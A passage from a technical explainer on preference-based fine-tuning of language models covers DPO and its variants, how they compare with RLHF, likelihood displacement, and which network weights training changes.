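| 69% | 8 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

Most datasets have one label per pair, so each pair on its own looks like the last row. In that case, no value of β limits the gap in DPO, which keeps growing until training ends or the influence of other pairs stops it.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy with zero IPO loss still gives a higher probability to the rejected response if the reference model did so by more than IPO's fixed target. At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, so a pair whose log-odds start at −8 nats ends at −3. IPO also controls only the odds between the two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that it does not keep either response's probability close to its starting value.

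### Unpaired labels: KTO

People who use a chatbot rarely compare two answers, but they may mark one as good or bad. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), learns from such labels. Its name refers to the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In the default setting, the loss for one response is

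$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = 1 - \sigma\left(\pm\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_0\right]\right)$$

with a plus sign for good responses and a minus sign for bad ones. The reference point $z_0$ is a rough estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The program computes it by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the batch. If training makes all responses to a prompt more likely regardless of quality, $z_0$ rises too and the loss doesn't improve.

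Unlike DPO, KTO also gives little weight to examples the policy gets badly wrong. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy ranks a pair wrongly by 60 nats. DPO gives that pair a weight of 0.998, close to the maximum of 1. KTO gives a good response that is 60 nats below the reference point a weight of 0.0025, where the maximum is 0.25. The low weight protects the model from wrong labels, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it can also make training ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

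When Ethayarajh and colleagues tested models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better, even though they made its data by splitting preference pairs into separate good and bad examples. With Llama 7B, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded 90% of the good examples. In another test, replacing DPO with KTO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems from 40.0 to 53.5. But Meng and colleagues found that DPO beat KTO on open-ended requests in all four of their setups. They tuned each method's settings separately, while the KTO paper's experiments mostly used DPO's default learning rate for every method. Neither result shows that one loss is better in general, and Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that the best choice depends on the task.

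### No reference model: SimPO and ORPO

The policy generates text without consulting the reference model, so a response can have a high implicit reward and still be unlikely. Meng and colleagues designed simple preference optimisation (SimPO) to remove this mismatch. Its score is the average log-probability per token under the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|} \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|} \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

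Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and γ is the margin by which the preferred response's score should exceed the other's. In this formula β only scales the score and is not the weight of a KL penalty. Without the division by length, the trained model wrote long, repetitive text.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss, so one stage of training can do both jobs. If $p$ is a response's typical probability per token (the geometric mean), the added term is

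$$-\lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p(y^+)}{1 - p(y^+)} - \log \frac{p(y^-)}{1 - p(y^-)}\right)$$

where λ sets its weight. With $p$ at 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, σ is 0.6 and the term is 0.51λ.

Meng and colleagues compared all these methods on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 requests. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each model's answer to its own, as a percentage adjusted for answer length. For the "SFT" columns, they fine-tuned a base model themselves, and for the "Instruct" columns, they started from the developer's finished chat model.

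| Method | Mistral 7B, SFT | Mistral 7B, Instruct | Llama 3 8B, SFT | Llama 3 8B, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO's designers ran the tests in which it leads, and they used a language model as the judge. The other variants' failure to beat plain DPO is stronger evidence, since the same researchers tuned them all. SimPO's loss also has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point. The policy's KL divergence from that point stayed fairly small in these runs. Meng and colleagues attribute this partly to a low learning rate and varied data, but they warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

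### Fresh samples: iterated and online DPO

Plain DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, which resemble the policy's outputs less and less as training goes on. In iterated DPO, developers stop after each round, use the current policy to generate new responses, collect preferences between them and run DPO again. Llama 3 was trained in six such rounds. Online DPO collects new pairs for every batch. Raheja and Pochhi also describe a hybrid, HyPO, which computes the preference loss on the stored pairs and a KL penalty on newly generated responses.

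At this volume, a model usually judges the new pairs. In D2PO, a method Lambert cites, a reward model labels new pairs during training. In their "Instruct" setups, Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five responses to each prompt before training, and a separate ranking model picked the best and the worst. DPO's loss needs no reward model, but one often labels the data and passes on any biases it has.

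According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, the online version of IPO, which trains on fresh samples, is equivalent to an algorithm called Nash-MD. Nash-MD searches for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy. Such a policy can exist even when preferences form a cycle and no single score fits them.

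### Which versions developers use

Open recipes such as *Limite 1B*, from November 2026, still use DPO, and some developers modify it. Lambert lists four recipes from 2025. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 recipes applied DPO to written reasoning after SFT. Liquid AI's LFM2 recipe used a length-normalised form of DPO, on data partly sampled from the model during training, before a final stage of RLVR. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 recipe combined DPO with binary classifier optimisation, using responses scored by a reward model. Like KTO, binary classifier optimisation learns from responses individually labelled good or bad.

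That list does not name IPO, SimPO or ORPO, but it does include length normalisation. Lambert thinks the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data. Developers disagree about which data works best. The Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 included responses from the model in training, so that DPO would act on text the model was likely to write. Olmo 3 instead paired responses from a strong model with responses from a weak one, a method SmolLM 3 also used. The theory behind this method is that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than which models wrote the responses.

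## Do RLHF and DPO produce the same model?

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective, so in theory the two methods have the same optimal policy. In practice they usually produce different models, because the derivation relies on conditions that real training does not meet.

### When they agree

RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy if raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the comparisons cover every response the policy could produce, each pair has unlimited labels, and the network can represent any distribution over responses.

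Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$. If $g$ is the gap between the two implicit rewards, the average DPO loss on the pair is

$$L(g) = -p \log \sigma(g) - (1 - p) \log \sigma(-g)$$

This is lowest where $\sigma(g) = p$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $p$ is also $\sigma$ of the true reward gap, so at the minimum the implicit gap equals the true one. If that holds for every pair, the policy is the RLHF optimum.

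Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove more generally that DPO picks the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the raters' choices, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true reward, DPO finds it and produces the same policy as RLHF would.

### Likelihood displacement

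The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities the model gives the two responses in each pair. If the preference data doesn't cover every response the model could give, training can therefore move probability to a response that appears in none of the pairs.

| Response | Probability before | Probability after | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, $y^+$ | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |
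| Rejected, $y^-$ | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| A third response, not in the data | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.10 |

The gap between the pair's log-ratios is 1.79 nats, so at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.608, even though the preferred response is now half as likely. This drop in the preferred response's probability is called likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the third response is another courteous letter to the professor, but harmful if that response is an insult.

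By 2024 several groups had noticed the effect and attributed it to limited model capacity, long responses or the SFT stage. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that it can occur even when DPO trains on one prompt at a time and each answer is a single token. Their prompts asked whether the model agrees with a statement. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

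| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a space before it, but also "Yes" |

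They found similar results with IPO, and with base models that had skipped SFT.

This happens because of how the network scores tokens. Its last layer holds a vector for each token, called the unembedding, and a token's score is the inner product of that vector with the network's internal state. A DPO step moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remaining direction may point towards a different token's vector.

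As a toy example, suppose one direction in the internal state runs from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is +1, towards "Yes". If the probabilities start at 0.60 for "No", 0.30 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", moving the state two units in that direction changes them to 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89. The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 2 to about 15, which improves the loss, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

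For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the internal states. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the internal states from which the network predicts each token of the two responses, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score means a more similar pair. They ran DPO on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, choosing each set from a different part of the score's range. The preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

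Their most worrying result came from training meant only to make models refuse unsafe prompts. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each prompt, and preferred refusals to other answers. The model was already fairly cautious, so for more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals and a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Results on held-out prompts were similar.

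Filtering the data prevented the fall in refusal rates. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but when they kept more, the rates fell again. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, without discarding any data, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

The setting was narrow, and Razin and colleagues take DPO's success at general instruction-following as a sign that displacement is often harmless there. It may do more harm in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and notes that only a few responses to a problem of this kind are correct. Probability that leaves a correct solution is therefore more likely to go to a wrong one.

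### Later fixes

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, point out that the two responses in a pair can be very similar. In one UltraFeedback pair, both are "Female." Their fix multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number slightly below 1, which weakens the downward push. It made preferred responses more likely than DPO did, but left a smaller gap between preferred and rejected ones. The fix only reduces the pressure towards displacement. With a multiplier of 0.95, the change in the first table would still lower the loss, to 0.613. The loss would rise only with a multiplier below about 0.28.

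Other proposals change the theory behind the loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to DPO never normalising the implicit reward over responses outside the data. It adds a term that mainly corrects very unlikely tokens. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the derivation with other measures of distance.

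Researchers also disagree about whether to discard the pairs that cause the problem. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping them but training on them differently, within a curriculum that accounts for difficulty. With Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback, its method did better than two earlier fixes that add a term to the DPO loss.

### Does the reference model have to be right already?

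Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, claim that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the data satisfies

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)}{\beta}$$

The left side is the reference model's log-odds for the preferred response. At the RLHF optimum, these log-odds have grown by the reward gap divided by β. The condition therefore requires the optimal policy to give $y^+$ a higher probability than $y^-$. With a reward gap of 0.8 and β = 0.1, the log-odds grow by 8 nats. A pair that starts at −5 ends at +3 and satisfies the condition, while one that starts at −12 ends at −4 and violates it.

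The proof of the "only if" part starts from the RLHF optimum for a pair that violates the condition, makes $y^+$ slightly more likely relative to $y^-$, and shows that the DPO loss falls. But this step counts the pair as if every rater had chosen $y^+$, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model a reward gap of 0.8 means that 69% of raters do. The table compares the two cases for the pair that starts at −12.

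| Log-odds of $y^+$ against $y^-$ | Implicit reward gap | Loss if every label favours $y^+$ | Average loss if 69% of labels do |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 (reference model) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −4 (RLHF optimum) | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.619 |
| +4 | 1.6 | 0.184 | 0.680 |
| +12 | 2.4 | 0.087 | 0.831 |

When the labels occur at Bradley–Terry frequencies, DPO's loss is lowest at the RLHF optimum, even though the pair violates the condition. When every label favours $y^+$, the loss keeps falling past that optimum. The same would happen for a pair that satisfies the condition, because the loss depends only on the implicit reward gap. Whether the two optima agree therefore depends on the labels, and the "if and only if" does not hold as stated. A later proof in the same paper gives DPO's optimal log-odds as the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β, which is also the RLHF value.

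The fixed-label case matters in practice because most datasets have one label per pair. But a reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem, so the problem is not a difference between DPO and RLHF.

The condition does identify a real limitation of both methods. Their common optimum makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the reference model, but the rejected response may still be more likely overall.

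Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs in one dataset violate the condition, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and β = 0.1. This figure is hard to interpret. The average reward correction was only 0.20 nats, which at that β means a reward gap of 0.02. Bradley–Terry raters would be almost evenly split over a gap that small, so the reward scores were probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. If they weren't, 45.5% is close to the share of pairs in which the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. Even a good model can easily do this when the preferred response is longer, because a response's probability shrinks with its length.

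They also weakened reference models by training them on rejected responses, then ran DPO from these models. DPO's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 15.5% to 17.2%, compared with 24.3% to 27.6% for their own method, which adds a larger margin to the loss for responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. A poor reference model therefore seems to hurt DPO more than it hurts their method. It is unclear how much DPO's win rate fell, because the tests from the undamaged model used a different judge.

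### When the network cannot represent the reward

A language model has far fewer weights than there are prompt–response pairs, so it can't set every probability independently. Gopalan and colleagues show that, under this constraint, DPO can make a policy worse even with unlimited preference labels whose frequencies match the Bradley–Terry model.

In their example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy starts with equal probabilities for all three. The policy has one parameter, θ, which it adds to A's score and subtracts from B's. Nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and raters prefer A, so DPO raises θ. This also makes B, the best response, less likely. The figures below are for β = 5.

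| | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, θ ≈ 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1.94 |
| RLHF with the true reward, θ ≈ −0.11 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.04 |

RLHF does better here because it chooses θ by its effect on the average reward of the policy's outputs, rather than by how often each pair appears in the data. This advantage depends on a good reward model. With enough labels, a flexible reward model could learn B's score from the few comparisons that include it, but reward models also have limited capacity. The example has only one parameter, so it shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is in models with billions of weights.

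### Coverage and fresh responses

Coverage measures how well the dataset represents the responses that a policy might produce. If a response makes up 1% of the data but 100% of a policy's output, the ratio between the two is 100. According to Raheja and Pochhi, Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that offline methods such as DPO need a limit on this ratio for every possible policy, while online reinforcement learning needs one only for the optimal policy.

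For instance, once the third response in the displacement example has a probability of 0.90, an RLHF policy generates it nine times out of ten. The reward model scores it each time, and the KL penalty applies to it. If the response is bad and the reward model gives it a low score, the next updates make it less likely. In plain DPO, nothing in the training data would lead to that correction.

However, the reward model was also trained on a limited set of responses. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which DPO learns from real human choices about responses that the policy may no longer write, while RLHF learns from estimated scores for responses that it does write.

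They compared the two on HH-RLHF, using GRPO for the reinforcement learning. As DPO moved further from the reference model, it kept getting better at predicting people's choices on held-out pairs, but its win rate against the reference model rose and then fell. This is over-optimisation without a separate reward model, and a developer who tracked only accuracy on held-out pairs would miss it. In the GRPO run, the reward score and the win rate rose together throughout the range tested, though the run may have stopped too early to show the decline that Gao and colleagues found in RLHF. At small KL divergences from the reference model, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at the same divergence.

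Using the policy's own responses in the preference pairs helps with coverage but does not prevent displacement. Displacement occurred in the refusal experiments even though the models had written the pairs themselves just before training. Two responses from the same model are often similar, and similarity within the pairs caused the displacement.

### Which reward generalises better?

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that DPO's implicit reward was consistently worse than separately trained reward models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

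This is puzzling, because the two kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and use the same data and loss, differing only in how they compute the score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue that the gap arises mainly because the implicit reward model relies more on superficial cues in the tokens. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal state, which can be similar for two answers that use different words. The implicit reward adds up changes in the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of "I am sorry" need not raise that of "my apologies" by the same amount, though they mean the same thing.

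The finding favours RLHF when the policy has begun producing responses unlike those in the data, because the better reward model can still score them usefully. The finding matters less when the policy's responses stay close to the data.

### Head-to-head tests

The best-known comparisons, by Xu and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues, date from 2024. Raheja and Pochhi cite them as evidence that PPO does better than DPO, particularly when the preference data are not diverse. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, switching from DPO to PPO improved results by up to 2.5%, while better preference data improved them by up to 8%.

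In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with many methods in the same codebase. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
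| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| Online reinforcement learning, best variant | 32.5 | 58.0 | Not tested |

At 1.5 billion parameters, online reinforcement learning beat DPO by 8.9 points, but at 0.5 billion it did slightly worse than DPO. Two other variants of online reinforcement learning fell well behind DPO at both sizes. The online runs had no KL penalty, so they are better evidence for training on newly generated responses than for standard RLHF. The choice of method hardly mattered outside the training task. On harder competition problems, the five methods tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another. None of the alternative DPO losses that Li tested was significantly better than the original.

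*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares trained models on HH-RLHF prompts, where no program can check the answer. It measures how often each model beat the developer's original chat model, leaving out ties.

| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO from the original chat model | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Direct reward training from the original chat model | 72.4% | 68.4% |
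| DPO after SFT | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward training after SFT | 73.8% | 75.9% |

DPO gave the best result for Qwen, but SFT alone had already reached 79.0%. Training Qwen directly on a reward gave much the same result from either starting point, while DPO's win rate depended heavily on the starting point. For Gemma, direct reward training was well ahead in both cases. The win rates come from separate comparisons with a common opponent, so they do not show how often one trained model would beat the other.

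The ranking also depends on which quality researchers measure. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* that DPO and KTO were best on factual accuracy, PPO and DPO were best on safety, and PPO was best at combining concise answers with useful initiative.

### The case for DPO

In DPO's defence, comparisons between online reinforcement learning and plain DPO partly test fresh data against stored data, not just one loss against another. Ivison and colleagues' results suggest that a team with limited time may gain more from better preference pairs than from switching to PPO. Displacement also has easy remedies, such as filtering the pairs or adding an SFT term.

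DPO also has practical advantages. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) states that its updates are less noisy than those of PPO or GRPO, and that the responses it trains on can come from any model. The paper also states that no theory guarantees that lowering the DPO loss raises the expected reward.

Online DPO addresses the objection about stale data, but it usually brings back a reward model to label the new pairs, and that model makes errors on unfamiliar responses. A method from He and colleagues keeps the human pairs and scores fresh responses with the policy's own implicit reward, so it needs no separate reward model. They report better results than with DPO, PPO or GRPO. However, no human judges the fresh responses, so training could reinforce mistakes in the implicit reward.

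## What changes inside the network?

RLHF and DPO can change any weight in the network. Researchers find out which ones changed by comparing copies of a model saved before and after training. They then trace how those changes alter the computation that turns a prompt into a response.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after each training stage. The paper counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. By this measure, 68.5% to 96% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, DPO or one of DPO's variants, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT.

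| Training | Model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96.0% |
| KTO | Llama 3 8B | 81.2% |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 86.5% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B | 76.9% |
| PPO, on mathematics | Mistral 7B | 80.8% |
| GRPO, on mathematics | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% |
| GRPO, on checkable answers | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |

The first six models in the table learned from examples of better and worse responses, and the last three used reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Unlike InstructGPT, none of them was trained against a reward model of people's general preferences, so the table contains no direct measurement of classic RLHF.

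The changes reached all layers about equally, except that the layer normalisation weights, which rescale the internal state between steps, hardly moved. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns in it, and the updates' average rank was over 99% of the maximum in the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked. An update that changes every row by a multiple of the same list of numbers has rank 1, even if it changes every weight. Changing only the diagonal of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix moves 0.1% of the weights, but the update has the maximum rank of 1,000.

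They also tested whether the unchanged weights had mattered during training, since a weight can move and then return. After an ordinary training run, they went back to the starting model and repeated the run on the same data, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, an online reinforcement learning method that scores the steps of a solution. The restricted models did slightly better than those from the ordinary runs, averaging 41.9 against 40.3 on reasoning tests for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 on mathematics for PRIME.

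The restricted and original models also had nearly the same weights, with 94.0% matching for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Much of this agreement comes from the frozen weights, which match by construction. In PRIME about 80% of the weights lay outside the trained subnetwork, so only about half of those inside it ended at matching values. With a tolerance ten times looser, all the weights matched. The experiment shows that the frozen weights did not need to change, but it offers no way to choose in advance which weights to train, because identifying them requires a full training run.

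Different runs tend to change the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run with a different random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, against 37% expected by chance. Even when both the method and the data differed, 59% of the weights that changed in a DPO run also changed in a PRIME run, against 23% expected by chance.

How many weights change depends far more on the training data than on the KL penalty. GRPO left 69.8% of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. DPO on responses unlike the model's own left less than 8% unchanged, while SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 91% unchanged. The gap between SFT and the other methods therefore seems to come largely from the data they usually train on, although their different training step sizes also contribute.

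### Updates that rounding hides

Training programs commonly keep two copies of each weight. A precise 32-bit copy accumulates the updates, and the network computes with a rounded 16-bit copy. The usual 16-bit format, bfloat16 (BF16), keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026), an update changes the rounded copy of a weight $w$ only if it is larger than roughly $|w|/256$.

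For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, 0.000003, the standard optimiser moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so this weight has to move in the same direction for about 26 steps before its rounded value changes. Only weights smaller than about 0.0008 change visibly after one such step.

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models on mathematics problems with GRPO and found that about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect during GRPO training of Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, by comparing the weights immediately before and after each transfer from the training program to the program that generates responses.

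| Number format | Weights unchanged by one update |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.54% |
| 16-bit (FP16, with finer steps than BF16) | 97.57% |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 99.39% |
| 8-bit | 99.93% |

Almost every weight therefore changes at every update, and the sparsity appears when the program rounds the result. These percentages are not comparable with those for finished models, because small changes add up over a run and eventually cross the rounding threshold. The percentages also come from reinforcement learning, not from training on preference pairs.

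Learning rates probably explain part of the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. Miahi and Belilovsky note that reinforcement learning usually needs lower rates than SFT, and their own runs became unstable above about 0.000005. DPO also uses very low learning rates, so rounding probably hides many of its updates, but they did not test this.

Developers normally release the 16-bit weights, so a weight that rounding left unchanged has no effect on how the released model differs from its starting point. The sparsity is real in that practical sense, but the small number of changed weights is not evidence that training found a compact set of weights responsible for the new behaviour.

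### Where the updates fall

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that rounding makes a real bias visible. They first replaced the fixed tolerance used to count unchanged weights. A tolerance of 0.00001 is negligible for a weight of 0.1 but is 10% of a weight of 0.0001, so small weights can change considerably and still count as unchanged. With a tolerance that scales with the size of the weight, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, compared with 0.6% to 19% after SFT. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged, but several models had changed much more than the earlier figures suggested.

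They then examined five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in either. In a middle layer, this overlap averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, against 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changed weights formed stripes along particular rows or columns. Rounding alone would not produce such a consistent pattern if updates were spread evenly.

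Their explanation concerns the structure that pretraining gives each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into independent patterns, ordered by how strongly each one amplifies its input. The strongest are called the principal directions. Reinforcement learning barely changed their strength or orientation, while SFT rotated them noticeably. The same difference appeared in a pair of 14-billion-parameter models with similar mathematics scores, so it does not simply reflect how much each model had learned. Zhu and colleagues also found that updates changed the individual weights that contribute most to the principal directions less often than would be expected by chance. They call such updates off-principal.

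Most of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. However, one DPO model and one SimPO model, both trained from Llama 3 8B Instruct, showed the same small rotations, and their updates also tended to avoid the principal weights. This suggests that the pattern extends to preference training, though two models from one starting point are a small sample.

To test whether the pretrained structure causes the bias, the researchers rewrote some layers of a 4-billion-parameter model before training it. They rotated the matrices, and in one layer also reordered the attention heads, without changing the network's outputs. After training, the locations of the updates in these layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than expected by chance, while the overlap in untouched layers stayed high.

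This shows that the layout of the pretrained weights determines where visible updates appear. It doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because rotating a matrix also changes which weights are small, and updates to small weights are the ones that survive rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that weight sizes alone would hide 95% to 98% of single-step updates. Zhu and colleagues had argued earlier that rounding alone cannot explain why visible changes stay concentrated in the same regions throughout training, because the 32-bit copy keeps accumulating updates. Their best evidence is probably the small rotation of the principal directions, because it does not depend on counting which weights changed.

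### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Training a model on a new task can damage its existing abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much SFT and GRPO cause it. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. The GRPO reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, not a measure of human preference, and there was no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings, and compared those that did equally well on the new task. The GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier performance on six unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT models lost much more, especially after training on mathematics.

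Mukherjee and colleagues had suggested that reinforcement learning preserves abilities because it changes fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the sparsity of updates, the size of the weight changes or the rank of the gradients predicted forgetting, and none did so consistently. The best predictor was the forward KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task.

They studied the relation most closely in a small image classifier. The network first learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer. Many different networks could therefore do the task correctly, some of them much further from the original than others. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this for one image of a 4.

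| | "4" | "8" | "0" | Odd digits | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Correct answers reweighted | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Trained on the label "0" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 3.49 |

Both trained versions are right 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning tends towards the second row because it samples the network's own answers and reinforces the correct ones. SFT moves the network towards whatever labels it is given. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. When the researchers used SFT with the correct labels closest to the network's original answers, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depended on how far training moved the answers, not on which algorithm was used.

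The relation is weaker in language models. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language experiments, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), a concurrent study, also found that GRPO forgot less than SFT and moved less in KL divergence, but the correlation between the two measures was only 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. It estimated the divergence from 100 examples, so noise may account for some of the difference.

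DPO may not share this advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute it to training on fresh samples from the model, which plain DPO does not use. If their explanation is right, DPO should forget less when its preference pairs come from the model being trained. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO also changed fewer weights in that case.

### How DPO made a model less toxic

Counting changed weights does not show what the changes do, so researchers have studied how DPO reduces toxic language, partly because software can score toxicity automatically. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. Each neuron detects a pattern in the network's internal state and adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to that state.

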